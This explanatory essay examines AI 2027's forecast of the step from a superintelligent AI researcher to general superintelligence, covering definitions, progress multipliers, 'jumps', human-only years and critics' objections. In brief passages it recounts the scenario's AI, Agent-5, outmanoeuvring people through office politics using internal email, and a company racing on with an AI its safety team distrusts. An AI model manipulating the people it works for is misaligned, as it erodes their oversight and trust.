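# From superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence: the last step in rapid-takeoff forecasts

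## The steps from automated coding to superintelligence

Some forecasters expect AI to become vastly better than people at AI research and then, within weeks or months, at every other kind of intellectual work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this forecast and gives dates for it. In its scenario, a superintelligent AI researcher, an AI far better than the best human at AI research, arrives in November 2027. General superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December. That leaves about a month for AI to become as good at medicine, law and running a firm as it is at AI research.

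*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story, starting in mid-2025, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Five people wrote it as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The other four were Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who came from AI policy work; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits into two branches in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that the company's safety team distrusts. The November and December dates come from the branch in which the company races on. The numbers behind the dates are in separate supplements. The supplement on "takeoff", meaning the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence,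 is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025).

The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely year, or close to it, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that the team mostly left the story's dates alone because moving them would have taken a lot of rewriting, but that the takeoff forecast did influence the spacing between milestones. That spacing is what matters for the last step, and it probably reflects the modelling better than the calendar year does. The team has since built a new model and moved its dates, first later and then earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to take over the whole job of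 AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

### Four milestones

The scenario reaches a **superhuman coder** in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, much faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that with 5% of its computing power, the company could run thirty agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. People still have work to do, because AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. AI researchers call this skill "research taste". In the story it is hard to train, since feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data to learn from.

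A **superhuman AI researcher**, which the scenario dates to August 2027, also has research taste. It can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same thirtyfold advantage in speed and numbers. By then, OpenBrain's human staff can barely follow the work.

The **superintelligent AI researcher** of November 2027 is better than the best human by a margin that the authors fix with a yardstick from inside the company. They take the gap between the median researcher and the best one, and put the AI twice that far above the best. They measure the gap in ratios, so twice the gap means squaring the ratio. When they asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best colleague rather than the median one, the typical answer for taste alone was 3.25 times. Two such jumps make a factor of about ten.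 (Eight friends of the authors is a thin basis for a number that does this much work, and the authors describe the whole forecast as resting substantially on intuition.)

**General superintelligence**, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December 2027. The story explains this step only briefly. In November the new system, Agent-5, has had no explicit training outside AI research, but it "can teach itself quickly to exceed top human experts" from easily available materials. The AI Futures Project's one worked example is office politics, where Agent-5 combines its general learning ability with the company's internal messages and email and soon manoeuvres better than any group of humans could. By December it is advising members of Congress and military leaders, and is useful for any task they bring to it.

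Office politics is a convenient first case because everything Agent-5 needs to study is already on OpenBrain's servers, which is not true of most professions.

### Why the forecast runs through AI research

OpenBrain trains its models for AI research before anything else because it is racing Chinese and American competitors and because each part of the research it automates speeds up the rest. The forecasters focus on the date when AI research becomes automated because, as Lifland told AXRP, very quick improvement in everything else could plausibly follow. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect other abilities to improve along the way, with varying lags.

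Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI research to be automated early because companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, the data is easy for them to get, and the work is almost all cognitive. They report an objection from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, who argued that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that machines might master ordinary labour sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires broad abilities, but this helps their case for a short last step, since a broad set of skills should carry over to other fields better than a narrow one. However, two of their three reasons for expecting AI research to come early, the easy data and the absence of physical work, don't apply to hospitals or armies.

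The quick improvement would come from what forecasters call a **software intelligence explosion**, which is very fast AI progress driven by AI improving its own algorithms and data on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips. AI researchers think of a change to the way models learn, write the code for an experiment, run it on the company's chips, and read the result. If the change helps, it goes into the training of the next model, which is a better researcher and so comes up with better changes. This whole loop can run inside the data centre. Better chips would help too, but a factory has to produce a new design before anyone can use it in quantity, while a company can apply a better algorithm almost immediately.

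But discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the balance with a number, *r*. Each time the total research effort put into AI software doubles, the value of the AIs' research labour doubles *r* times. Each round of improvement takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, but progress slows if *r* is below 1, even with AIs doing all the work. Their median estimate of *r* is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose economic model of takeoff they adapted, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil and Barnett think *r* is near or below 1 after accounting for the chips and data that experiments need, in which case the intelligence explosion would probably end before the last step. This serious disagreement is about how fast AI research can accelerate. Someone could accept Kokotajlo and Lifland's value of *r* and still doubt that an excellent AI researcher would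 be excellent at much else a month later.

### The progress multiplier

The forecast converts these steps into dates using a **progress multiplier**, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 250, the forecast's estimate for a superintelligent AI researcher, software research that would take humans a year takes about a day and a half.

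| Milestone | Scenario date | Progress multiplier | Time for one year of human-only research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 73 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 15 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 35 hours |
| General superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |

The multiplier already includes the time experiments spend running on the chips, so its early values are modest. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would go only about 5 times faster, because the teams would still have to wait for results, argue about them and choose what to try next. The later jump from 25 to 250 is the factor of ten from the survey on research taste. The AI has the same chips but picks experiments that teach it more.

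The multiplier is a relative speed, so it can be enormous even as absolute gains shrink. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off. The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of recent AI progress. In the story's June 2027, the multiplier is 10, but AI as a whole is advancing only about 5 times as fast as it otherwise would.

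The multiplier applies only to research on AI software. A multiplier of 250 at the company that designed a drug would not shorten a two-year trial of that drug to three days.

### How an AI acquires a skill it lacks

Whether that last limit matters depends on how an AI would become good at medicine. A present-day AI model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The **learning algorithm** is the procedure that adjusts those numbers during training, and it is separate from the trained model it produces. A company might have a model that drafts excellent contracts but still have a poor learning algorithm, if the model needed millions of contracts to learn the skill. The difference matters for the last step because a better learning algorithm could help with any subject, whereas more practice at coding may not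 make a model any better at law.

A model is first trained to predict a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Much of the later training happens in **reinforcement-learning environments**, which are constructed tasks where the model acts and receives a score. The learning algorithm then changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Early in the story, OpenBrain's environments give the model some chips and instructions for experiments to code up. Later ones give a thousand copies of the model a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and score them on how impressive the results are.

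To compute that score, the designer needs **ground truth**, a reliable signal from the world of whether an attempt succeeded. Tests can provide this signal for code, but research is harder to score. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine environments that might teach research, such as ones where a model has to improve on the best published result or predict the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. They concede that ground truth for such tasks seems really hard to get, and that this could be a "huge conceptual blocker" even for the step from coder to researcher. But they add that the difficulty doesn't affect every task, and that some coding goals, such as clean and secure code that does what the scientist wanted, are hard to score too. They think whatever worked for those goals may work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering".

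How much practice a model needs in such environments depends on its **sample efficiency**, meaning how little data or practice it needs to acquire a skill. People are far more sample-efficient than systems built on language models, which the AI Futures Project describes as seeming to need many orders of magnitude more data and computing power to reach human-level performance. In its scenario, OpenBrain's AIs narrow that gap during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the possibility that sample efficiency is mainly a property of the learning algorithm and the network's design, and much less of any particular model or environment. If so, an AI researcher could improve it once, inside the data centre, and every field would benefit.

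Training a model on one kind of task may also improve it at another, which is called **transfer**. In the story, the environments that teach an early model to code and browse the web also make it a good hacker. Hacking is close to coding, so this is about the easiest kind of transfer. But Kokotajlo and Lifland think many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher would also carry over to other fields, especially if its training included environments designed to teach general skills.

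In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that the link is so simple. He argues that evidence of faster AI research is evidence only about AI research, and that people who expect a slow transition mostly expect it to wait on things outside the company, such as data from other fields. He finds that view plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question. It remains unclear what a superb AI researcher would need to become superb at medicine, law, war or running a firm, and whether it could work that out from what is already in the data centre or would have to learn it from patients, courts, battlefields and customers.

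## What the forecasts count as general superintelligence

Forecasters differ on what an AI must be able to do to count as generally superintelligent, and the definition affects how much a superb AI researcher still has to learn. Ajeya Cotra, editor of the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The last step in AI 2027 takes about a month, so its length is especially sensitive to how the definition is worded.

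### Twice the gap between the best and the median

Kokotajlo and Lifland require general superintelligence to exceed the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best professional and the median one. Their standard for a superintelligent AI researcher is the same, except that it takes the median from one company's staff instead of the whole profession. Suppose the world's best AI researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median researcher at OpenBrain and 6 times as good as the median researcher in the whole profession. A superintelligent AI researcher would then have to be about 10 times as good as the best human (3.25 squared), and a general superintelligence 36 times as good (6 squared). So a superintelligent AI researcher may still have to improve at AI research to count as generally superintelligent.

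The numbers grow this quickly because Kokotajlo and Lifland measure skill on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose the median lawyer checks 10 contracts a day to a given standard and the best lawyer checks 30. The best lawyer is ahead by a factor of 3, so twice that lead is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and the AI has to check 270. If *m* is the median lawyer's output, *b* the best lawyer's and *a* the AI's, the rule is:

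log *a* − log *b* = 2 × (log *b* − log *m*), which gives *a* = *b* × (*b*/*m*)²

With ordinary subtraction, the gap between the lawyers would be 20 contracts and the AI would need to check only 70.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the margin as two doublings more than the best person's lead over the median, but their own arithmetic uses the squared ratio. Two doublings on top of a factor of 3 make a factor of 12, or 360 contracts. The two versions agree only if the best person is exactly 4 times as good as the median, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed about AI companies before they saw their survey results.

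Contracts are easy to count, but performance on many tasks has a ceiling. Suppose the median radiologist reads 90% of scans correctly and the best reads 97%. The best is 1.08 times as good, so the AI would have to be 1.16 times as good as the best and read 113% of scans correctly, which is impossible. The requirement becomes possible if we count errors for the same people and scans. The median radiologist makes 10 errors per hundred scans and the best makes 3, so the AI may make about 0.27, or one in 370 scans. Even that may be out of reach if one scan in a hundred doesn't contain enough information to be read correctly. Plenty of ordinary work has a similar ceiling. A good payroll clerk already pays everyone the right amount on time, so an AI could do the job faster or more cheaply, but not more correctly.

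Other tasks leave room for improvement but have no agreed measure. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, discusses this problem for games where one player's gain need not be another's loss, as in most negotiations. It isn't clear what "superhuman" means in these games, so the paper's definition relies partly on human experts, who must judge that the AI's strategy is not below average. Such judgments might be good enough to test competence, but they would be a poor test of twice the gap, because the experts would have to say how far a legal ruling or a battle plan surpasses the best that any person could produce.

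Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks an AI against people instead of measuring it in units. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an older and vaguer term for AI that can do roughly everything people can.) *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) explains that a competent system outperforms more than half of people at a task, an expert system more than 90%, a virtuoso system more than 99%, and a superhuman system everyone. The framework rates breadth separately, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the link between percentiles and levels still needs to be specified more fully. For the last step, the larger limitation is that the ranking stops at the best human, so an AI slightly better than every lawyer gets the same grade as one nine times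 better.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced AI 2027's forecasting model in December 2025, extends the ranking to an imaginary population of researchers, as if the company had hired on an unlimited number of parallel Earths. It converts an AI's percentile in that population into standard deviations above the median. A standard deviation is a unit of spread; on a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one above the median and about 2% are more than two above. The best of 1,000 researchers would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An AI that is above that researcher by twice that distance would be at about 9.3, a level that roughly one person in 10²⁰ would reach.

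This works for anything people can rank, so the radiologist example no longer produces two different answers. There is still a ceiling, because if some radiologists already read every readable scan correctly, an AI can only tie with them. Nobody can observe a rank of one in 10²⁰, so that number has to come from assumptions about how ability varies. This makes it useful in a forecasting model but not much use for deciding whether superintelligence has arrived.

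### Automating 95% of remote jobs

The AI Futures Model also has tests that are closer to something a person could check. They cover general superintelligence and a weaker milestone called **top-expert-dominating AI** (TED-AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI qualifies as TED-AI if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. General superintelligence must be able to do this at a higher standard, "qualitatively" twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

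The AI must be able to do any 10% of these jobs with half of the country's AI computing power, which rules out a system that needs a whole data centre to do one accountant's job. The AI doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, since there might not be enough chips.

The AI Futures Project also changed who counts as the median professional. In AI 2027 this was the median person in the field, so the bar depended on how selective the field was. If a small profession admits only brilliant people, its median member is close to its best, and an AI needs only a small lead over the best to be twice as far ahead of them as they are of the median. The new definition uses the hypothetical median result if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task. This applies the same standard to every profession, but it replaces professionals who could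 be tested with a group that includes people who never had the training.

The 95% figure also puts a number on "virtually all", a phrase Lifland also used in his AXRP interview, whereas AI 2027 used "every". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog had complained that a definition of AGI in these terms left "virtually" undefined. But the figure is a share of jobs, and jobs aren't spread evenly over skills, so an AI might pass even if it failed at a number of difficult professions with few workers. The TED-AI test also looks easier than its name suggests, because to automate a job, an AI only has to do it about as well as the current worker, who is rarely a top expert.

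The word "remote" limits the test to work that someone can do through a computer. This excludes surgeons, nurses, electricians, infantry and laboratory technicians, as well as much of what a manager or a doctor learns in person. A remote employee can still get physical work done by asking other people to do it, and presumably an AI could too. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’* describes TED-AI as better than the best humans at any remote computer task, and adds that such AIs could use human physical labour to build robots.

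The three-month preparation period may be the most important part of the test, because an AI could meet the standard without already knowing how to do most of these jobs, as long as it could learn them in that time. With a large technology company's money, it could buy records, hire professionals to demonstrate their work and pay for more training. So the test already lets the AI learn from outside the data centre. AI 2027's written definition has no preparation period, although Agent-5 in the story also has to teach itself other fields.

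### Outperforming an organisation

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares superintelligence with groups of people instead of individuals. The report, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers several routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must exceed large groups of experts in virtually all domains of human activity. The report's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The AI must reliably do better than this group, and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

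The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, and no AI could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining superintelligence as a system that does equally well with or without a large group of human helpers, but they reject this definition, partly because it might be even harder to meet, by a wide margin. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also compares AI with groups, describing superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can.

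An organisation sounds like a much stricter standard than the best professional, but many copies of an AI working together might make up some of the difference. Twenty thousand experts do 200,000 years of work in a decade. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that OpenBrain could run the equivalent of 50,000 top researchers at thirty times human speed, which comes to 1.5 million years of work every year. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, so a group of AIs might qualify even if each is only as good as a top expert. That depends on how well the work can be divided. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect thirty times as many researchers to speed up AI research only about threefold. Conversely, an AI could be twice the gap above the best drug developer and still do worse than a pharmaceutical company.

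Genewein and colleagues say that measuring general intelligence above the human level with any finite set of tests is an unsolved problem. They place expert-level performance across many fields, which is roughly TED-AI, between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

### Knowing, learning and acting

People arguing about general superintelligence often confuse three abilities: already knowing how to do a job, being able to learn it quickly, and being able to change the physical world. In cancer treatment, an AI that can choose the right treatment for a patient today has the first ability. One that could do so only after a month with a hospital's records and staff has the second. Producing the drug and giving it to the patient requires the third, for which the AI would also need a factory and either robots or people willing to follow its instructions.

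Some definitions centre on learning. One collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire skills it was not designed or trained for. Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, expects the first superintelligence to be "a superhuman learner", according to VentureBeat. Genewein and colleagues express this idea mathematically with the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate and score, with more weight on simpler tasks. The agent starts each task without knowing its rules, so the score depends on how quickly it works them out. They therefore say that the proper comparison is between learning algorithms, not trained models. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as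 a guide.

Changing the physical world is a separate stage in most of these forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 has an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial explosion, with robots building more robots, in 2028. Cotra separates the stages by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working. If output would rise, she says AI has reached "supremacy" in that sector, as it already has in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. Supremacy in AI research would produce AIs that learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Supremacy in AI production, which covers chip factories, mines and power plants, would then mostly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to control. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a related milestone, a population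 of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without people.

Not every definition specifies cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans at "virtually all tasks". It also objects that AI could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car.

| Definition | Must already know the skills | May learn them after the test begins | Must act on the physical world |
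|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's general superintelligence | Yes, for every cognitive task | No preparation period | No |
| AI Futures Model's TED-AI and general superintelligence | No | Yes, for three months | No |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | No | Yes, while it works on the problem | Unclear: the standard covers virtually all human activity, but the report leaves forecasts of robotics aside |
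| Cotra's supremacy in AI production | Yes, for the whole supply chain | No preparation period | Yes |

An objection to one of these definitions may not apply to another. One objection is that OpenBrain's servers don't contain the information an AI would need to become an excellent doctor. If so, this counts directly against AI 2027's definition, because the AI would have to get that information before it qualified. The AI Futures Model's definition gives the AI three months and a great deal of money to find it, so a critic would also have to argue that the AI would learn too slowly or that medicine can't supply enough feedback in that time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* fits the second definition better, since it expects an AI researcher to produce a much better learning algorithm first and the data from other fields to come afterwards. The objection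 that drug trials and factories take years applies mainly to Cotra's production milestone, and to anyone who expects new cures as soon as general superintelligence arrives.

Whether a definition requires an AI to have a skill already or only to be able to learn it can also move the date by more than the length of the last step. Suppose an AI on 1 December has never seen a hospital's records but could become a superhuman diagnostician by the end of February. It could count as generally superintelligent on 1 December under the AI Futures Model's test, but not until the end of February under AI 2027's definition. AI 2027's story requires the stricter definition because its AI is already advising members of Congress and military leaders in December.

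A definition that leaves out physical work can still include cognitive tasks that people learn through physical work. Choosing which reaction to try next, for example, is a cognitive task that a chemist could do from home, but much of the judgement it takes comes from reactions that failed in a laboratory. An AI that takes over this task may still need results from people who work in laboratories, unless it can get the same judgement from existing records or simulations.

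## How AI 2027's authors estimated a last step of two months

The last step takes about a month in AI 2027's story, but about two months in the forecast behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median time from superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence at 0.16 years, or 58 days, with an 80% interval from 0.01 years (less than four days) to more than a century. The story is faster because they kept adjusting the forecast after setting the story's dates.

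Their median dates for the two milestones, November 2027 and April 2028, are five months apart, although they estimated 58 days for the step between them. The gap is longer because each step in the forecast has some chance of taking years, and the more steps there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them does. This makes the median date for the last milestone later than the date you get by adding up the median steps. Lifland told AXRP that his newer forecast shows the same effect. His median dates for full coding automation and TED-AI are three years apart, although his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years.

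### Human-only years

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the last step would take without any help from AI, and then how much AI would speed it up. They measure the first quantity in **human-only years**. Suppose OpenBrain has just built a superintelligent AI researcher but cannot use it for research. The human-only years are how long its human staff would take to build general superintelligence themselves, with no new hires and no extra computing power.

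In the simplest case, the calendar time is the time people would need for the step divided by the progress multiplier. In Lifland's AXRP example, a step that would take people three years takes three-fifths of a year when AI makes research five times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the last step would take 95 human-only years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000. They think the upper end is probably too high, but they find it at least conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before general superintelligence if nobody added more chips.

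### One and a half jumps

Nobody knows from experience how long people would need to turn a superintelligent AI researcher into a general superintelligence, so the forecast compares this step with the one before it. A **jump** is the difference in skill between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one. By definition, it is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one.

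Part of the last step is further improvement at AI research, because the standard for general superintelligence is measured from the median of the whole profession, which is lower than the median of the company's researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median machine-learning professional is slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading AI company. If that worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the best researcher is just under two gaps above the profession's median. The AI must be twice that far above the best researcher, or just under four gaps. It is already two gaps above, so slightly less than two gaps remain, which is slightly less than one jump. In the comments on Steve Newman's critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), one of the forecasters put this remaining distance at about three-quarters of a jump.

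Another passage in the forecast suggests that three-quarters of a jump is too low. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the median researcher at a frontier AI company probably has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. The AI has to improve its taste by the square of that ratio, and each jump multiplies taste by about 10.6. A ratio of 3 therefore requires 0.9 jumps, and a ratio of 10 requires almost 2. Three-quarters of a jump would be right only if the ratio were about 2.4.

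The rest of the last step is breadth, or becoming as good at every other cognitive task as at AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this takes about half a jump, because they expect many of the skills of a superb AI researcher to transfer to other fields. The half-jump is an amount of extra capability, not a period of studying law or medicine. It is about as large as the gap between the median researcher at a leading AI company and the best one, and they expect an AI that improves by that much to be good enough at everything else.

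The two parts add up to 1.25 jumps, which the forecast raises to 1.5, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. The published explanation is that *r*, the return on research effort, will increase. This looks like a slip, because if *r* rose, each improvement would need less research, which should lower the estimate. The forecaster who explained the sum under Newman's post said that *r* would decrease, which would justify a higher number.

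### From jumps to years

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their formula for turning jumps into human-only years, but not the working for their median case. The working below puts their median inputs into the formula. Any figure not credited to them is calculated from their numbers, and they haven't endorsed it.

AI 2027 makes a "quick estimate" that all the AI software research up to the point where an AI matches the company's median researcher comes to about 10 years of work at the 2025 rate. It then allows 5 more human-only years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, for a total of 15 years, or 1.5 times as much.

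The formula keeps *r* constant, so equal gains in skill take equal proportional increases in total research effort. The gap between the median and the best researcher took a 1.5-fold increase, so a jump, which is two such gaps, takes a 2.25-fold increase (1.5 × 1.5). Total effort therefore rises from 15 years to 33.75 by the time OpenBrain has a superintelligent AI researcher. The increase of 18.75 years rounds to the 19 that Kokotajlo and Lifland publish for that step.

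Every further jump also multiplies the total by 2.25. If *J* is the number of jumps in the last step:

human-only years = 33.75 × (2.25^*J* − 1)

This gives about 80 years for 1.5 jumps. The published median is 95 because the simulation draws several uncertain inputs at once, and the median result of many draws isn't always the result of the median inputs. Each jump takes longer than the one before, with the first taking 42 years, the second 95 and the third 214. The half-jump of breadth therefore takes about 17 human-only years if it comes first, and about 31 if it comes after the three-quarters of a jump in AI research.

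### From 95 years to 58 days

If the progress multiplier stayed at 250, work that would take humans alone 95 years would be done in about four and a half months. The forecast is two months because the multiplier rises to 2,000 along the way.

The 2,000 also comes from counting jumps. One jump makes research about ten times as fast, so 1.25 jumps would make it about 18 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce this to 8 because they expect *r* to fall, and 8 × 250 is 2,000. They assume that the multiplier rises exponentially, meaning by the same percentage for each human-only year of work the AIs complete. The calendar time is then:

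(95 ÷ 250) × (1 − 1/8) ÷ ln 8 = 0.16 years

The published estimate for the last step is 58 days, which implies an average speed-up of about 600. If the half-jump of breadth comes first, it takes about 25 days even with the multiplier constant at 250.

The final multiplier makes little difference to the estimate, much less than the number of human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would go basically the same way if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000, and the formula supports this, since the last step would then take 75 days.

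| Assumption | Human-only years | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Published median | 95 | 58 days |
| Breadth costs 2 jumps (about 3 in total) | 351 | 7 months |
| Breadth costs 5 jumps (about 6 in total) | 4,345 | 7 years |
| 1.5 jumps, but 10 human-only years from median to superhuman AI researcher, not 5 | 560 | 11 months |

Both of the larger figures for breadth are consistent with the forecast. Its interval for the whole last step reaches 7.5 jumps, and the shape of its distribution implies about a 29% chance of more than 3 jumps and a 13% chance of more than 6. So an estimate that the last step will take years is above Kokotajlo and Lifland's median but within the range they consider plausible.

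The table keeps the final multiplier at 2,000, which may be too pessimistic for the cases with more jumps. If every jump made AI research ten times as fast, six jumps would take about 15 months instead of 7 years. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the AI becomes broader. If it becomes good at law by becoming more capable in general, it should also become a better AI researcher, but there is no obvious reason for AI research to speed up if the AI just learns a lot about law.

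The table's last row changes a guess about an earlier part of the forecast, the number of human-only years needed to get from the company's median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher. Ten years is one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's own worked cases, and it implies a value of *r* close to the one Davidson proposed in 2022. Their 80% interval for this guess is 1 to 25 years. With the number of jumps held at 1.5, the last step takes less than three days at the low end and about 30 years at the high end. The guess has this much effect because it determines how much work a jump takes. If people need many years to cover the distance between a median researcher and the best one, the same formula makes every later distance take an enormous amount of work.

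The five years come mostly from four possibilities for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, so the step takes no time. They give a 25% chance that it requires new training environments that use no more computing power than the old ones, which would take people about two years. They give a 30% chance that it requires environments that use much more computing power, and a 30% chance that it requires new methods to solve a scientific problem, and allow about five years for each. They cite the many similar barriers AI researchers overcame in the previous decade as a reason to expect a scientific problem to take years, not decades. Their example is the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later game-playing system that needs far less practice.

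### Where the guesses came from

Some of the forecast's inputs are based on at least a little data. People at AI companies have watched good and mediocre researchers at work, so forecasters can survey them about how much the difference matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland could not ask anyone with comparable experience about breadth, because nobody has watched a superhuman AI researcher learn medicine.

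Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for independent estimates of the earlier steps, but not of the last one. Three of the forecasters estimated the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. Their combined median was 11.5 human-only years, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected the step to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. Dividing the first median by the second suggests, roughly, an average speed-up of about 11, compared with about 64 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures. If the speed-up in the last step were smaller in the same proportion, the estimate of 58 days for that step would become about 11 months.

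The half-jump for breadth is probably Lifland's own guess. According to the forecast, he and Kokotajlo each chose some inputs and didn't have time to estimate them all independently. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo had ideas about the human-only years for part of the forecast, and that he roughly extended those ideas to more milestones. Lifland considers these years the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

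Newman cited the passage on the last step as an example of a wider problem. There, the forecast guesses that the step has two parts, then guesses the size of each, and these guesses depend on earlier ones. He argued that because most of the forecast's guesses build on each other in this way instead of serving as checks on each other, confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any single guess. He also called the forecast a much better model than he could have built himself.

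A commenter on Newman's post thought that the transfer of skills to other fields needed more argument, given its importance to the conclusion. In Lifland's reply, included in Newman's follow-up *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he argued that a fully superhuman AI researcher must be able to pursue long projects in many different situations, and that this ability should carry over well to other work. He added that once AIs learn from data more efficiently than people do, they can quickly pick up the knowledge a new field requires. He agreed that the forecast hadn't justified the step thoroughly, and said this was because "we didn't get around to it".

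Both arguments suggest that breadth requires little further progress, but neither implies a particular number of jumps. An AI could carry over all its planning skills and learn very efficiently, and still need two jumps to gain breadth rather than half of one. The second argument also holds only if the knowledge is available somewhere for the AI to learn.

The calculation is still useful, because it shows what someone has to believe to expect a two-month last step. But the 58-day result isn't evidence that a superintelligent AI researcher needs little further progress to become generally superintelligent, because that is one of the calculation's assumptions. In a disclaimer they added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that there isn't enough evidence to forecast takeoff conclusively by extrapolation, so judgement is unavoidable. That is fair, and it applies to their critics too,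 since anyone who rejects the half-jump and still wants to forecast the last step has to guess a different number. The AI Futures Project has since replaced this model and describes its old estimate of *r* as crude.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

Dividing human-only years by a multiplier assumes that everything people would do in those years speeds up by the same factor. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why this assumption might fail. If a task takes 10% of a project's time and nobody can speed it up, the whole project can go at most 10 times as fast, even if everything else becomes instant. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the tasks that don't get faster can take no more than 0.05% of the original time, which is about one hour in a working year.

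Kokotajlo and Lifland report that a few people have raised this objection with them, citing gathering data from humans as an example of a slow task. Their main reply is that the time each task takes now doesn't limit how fast research as a whole can go. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, research could go more than twice as fast, because the company would learn more from each experiment. About human data, they say only that synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models, will probably ease the problem.

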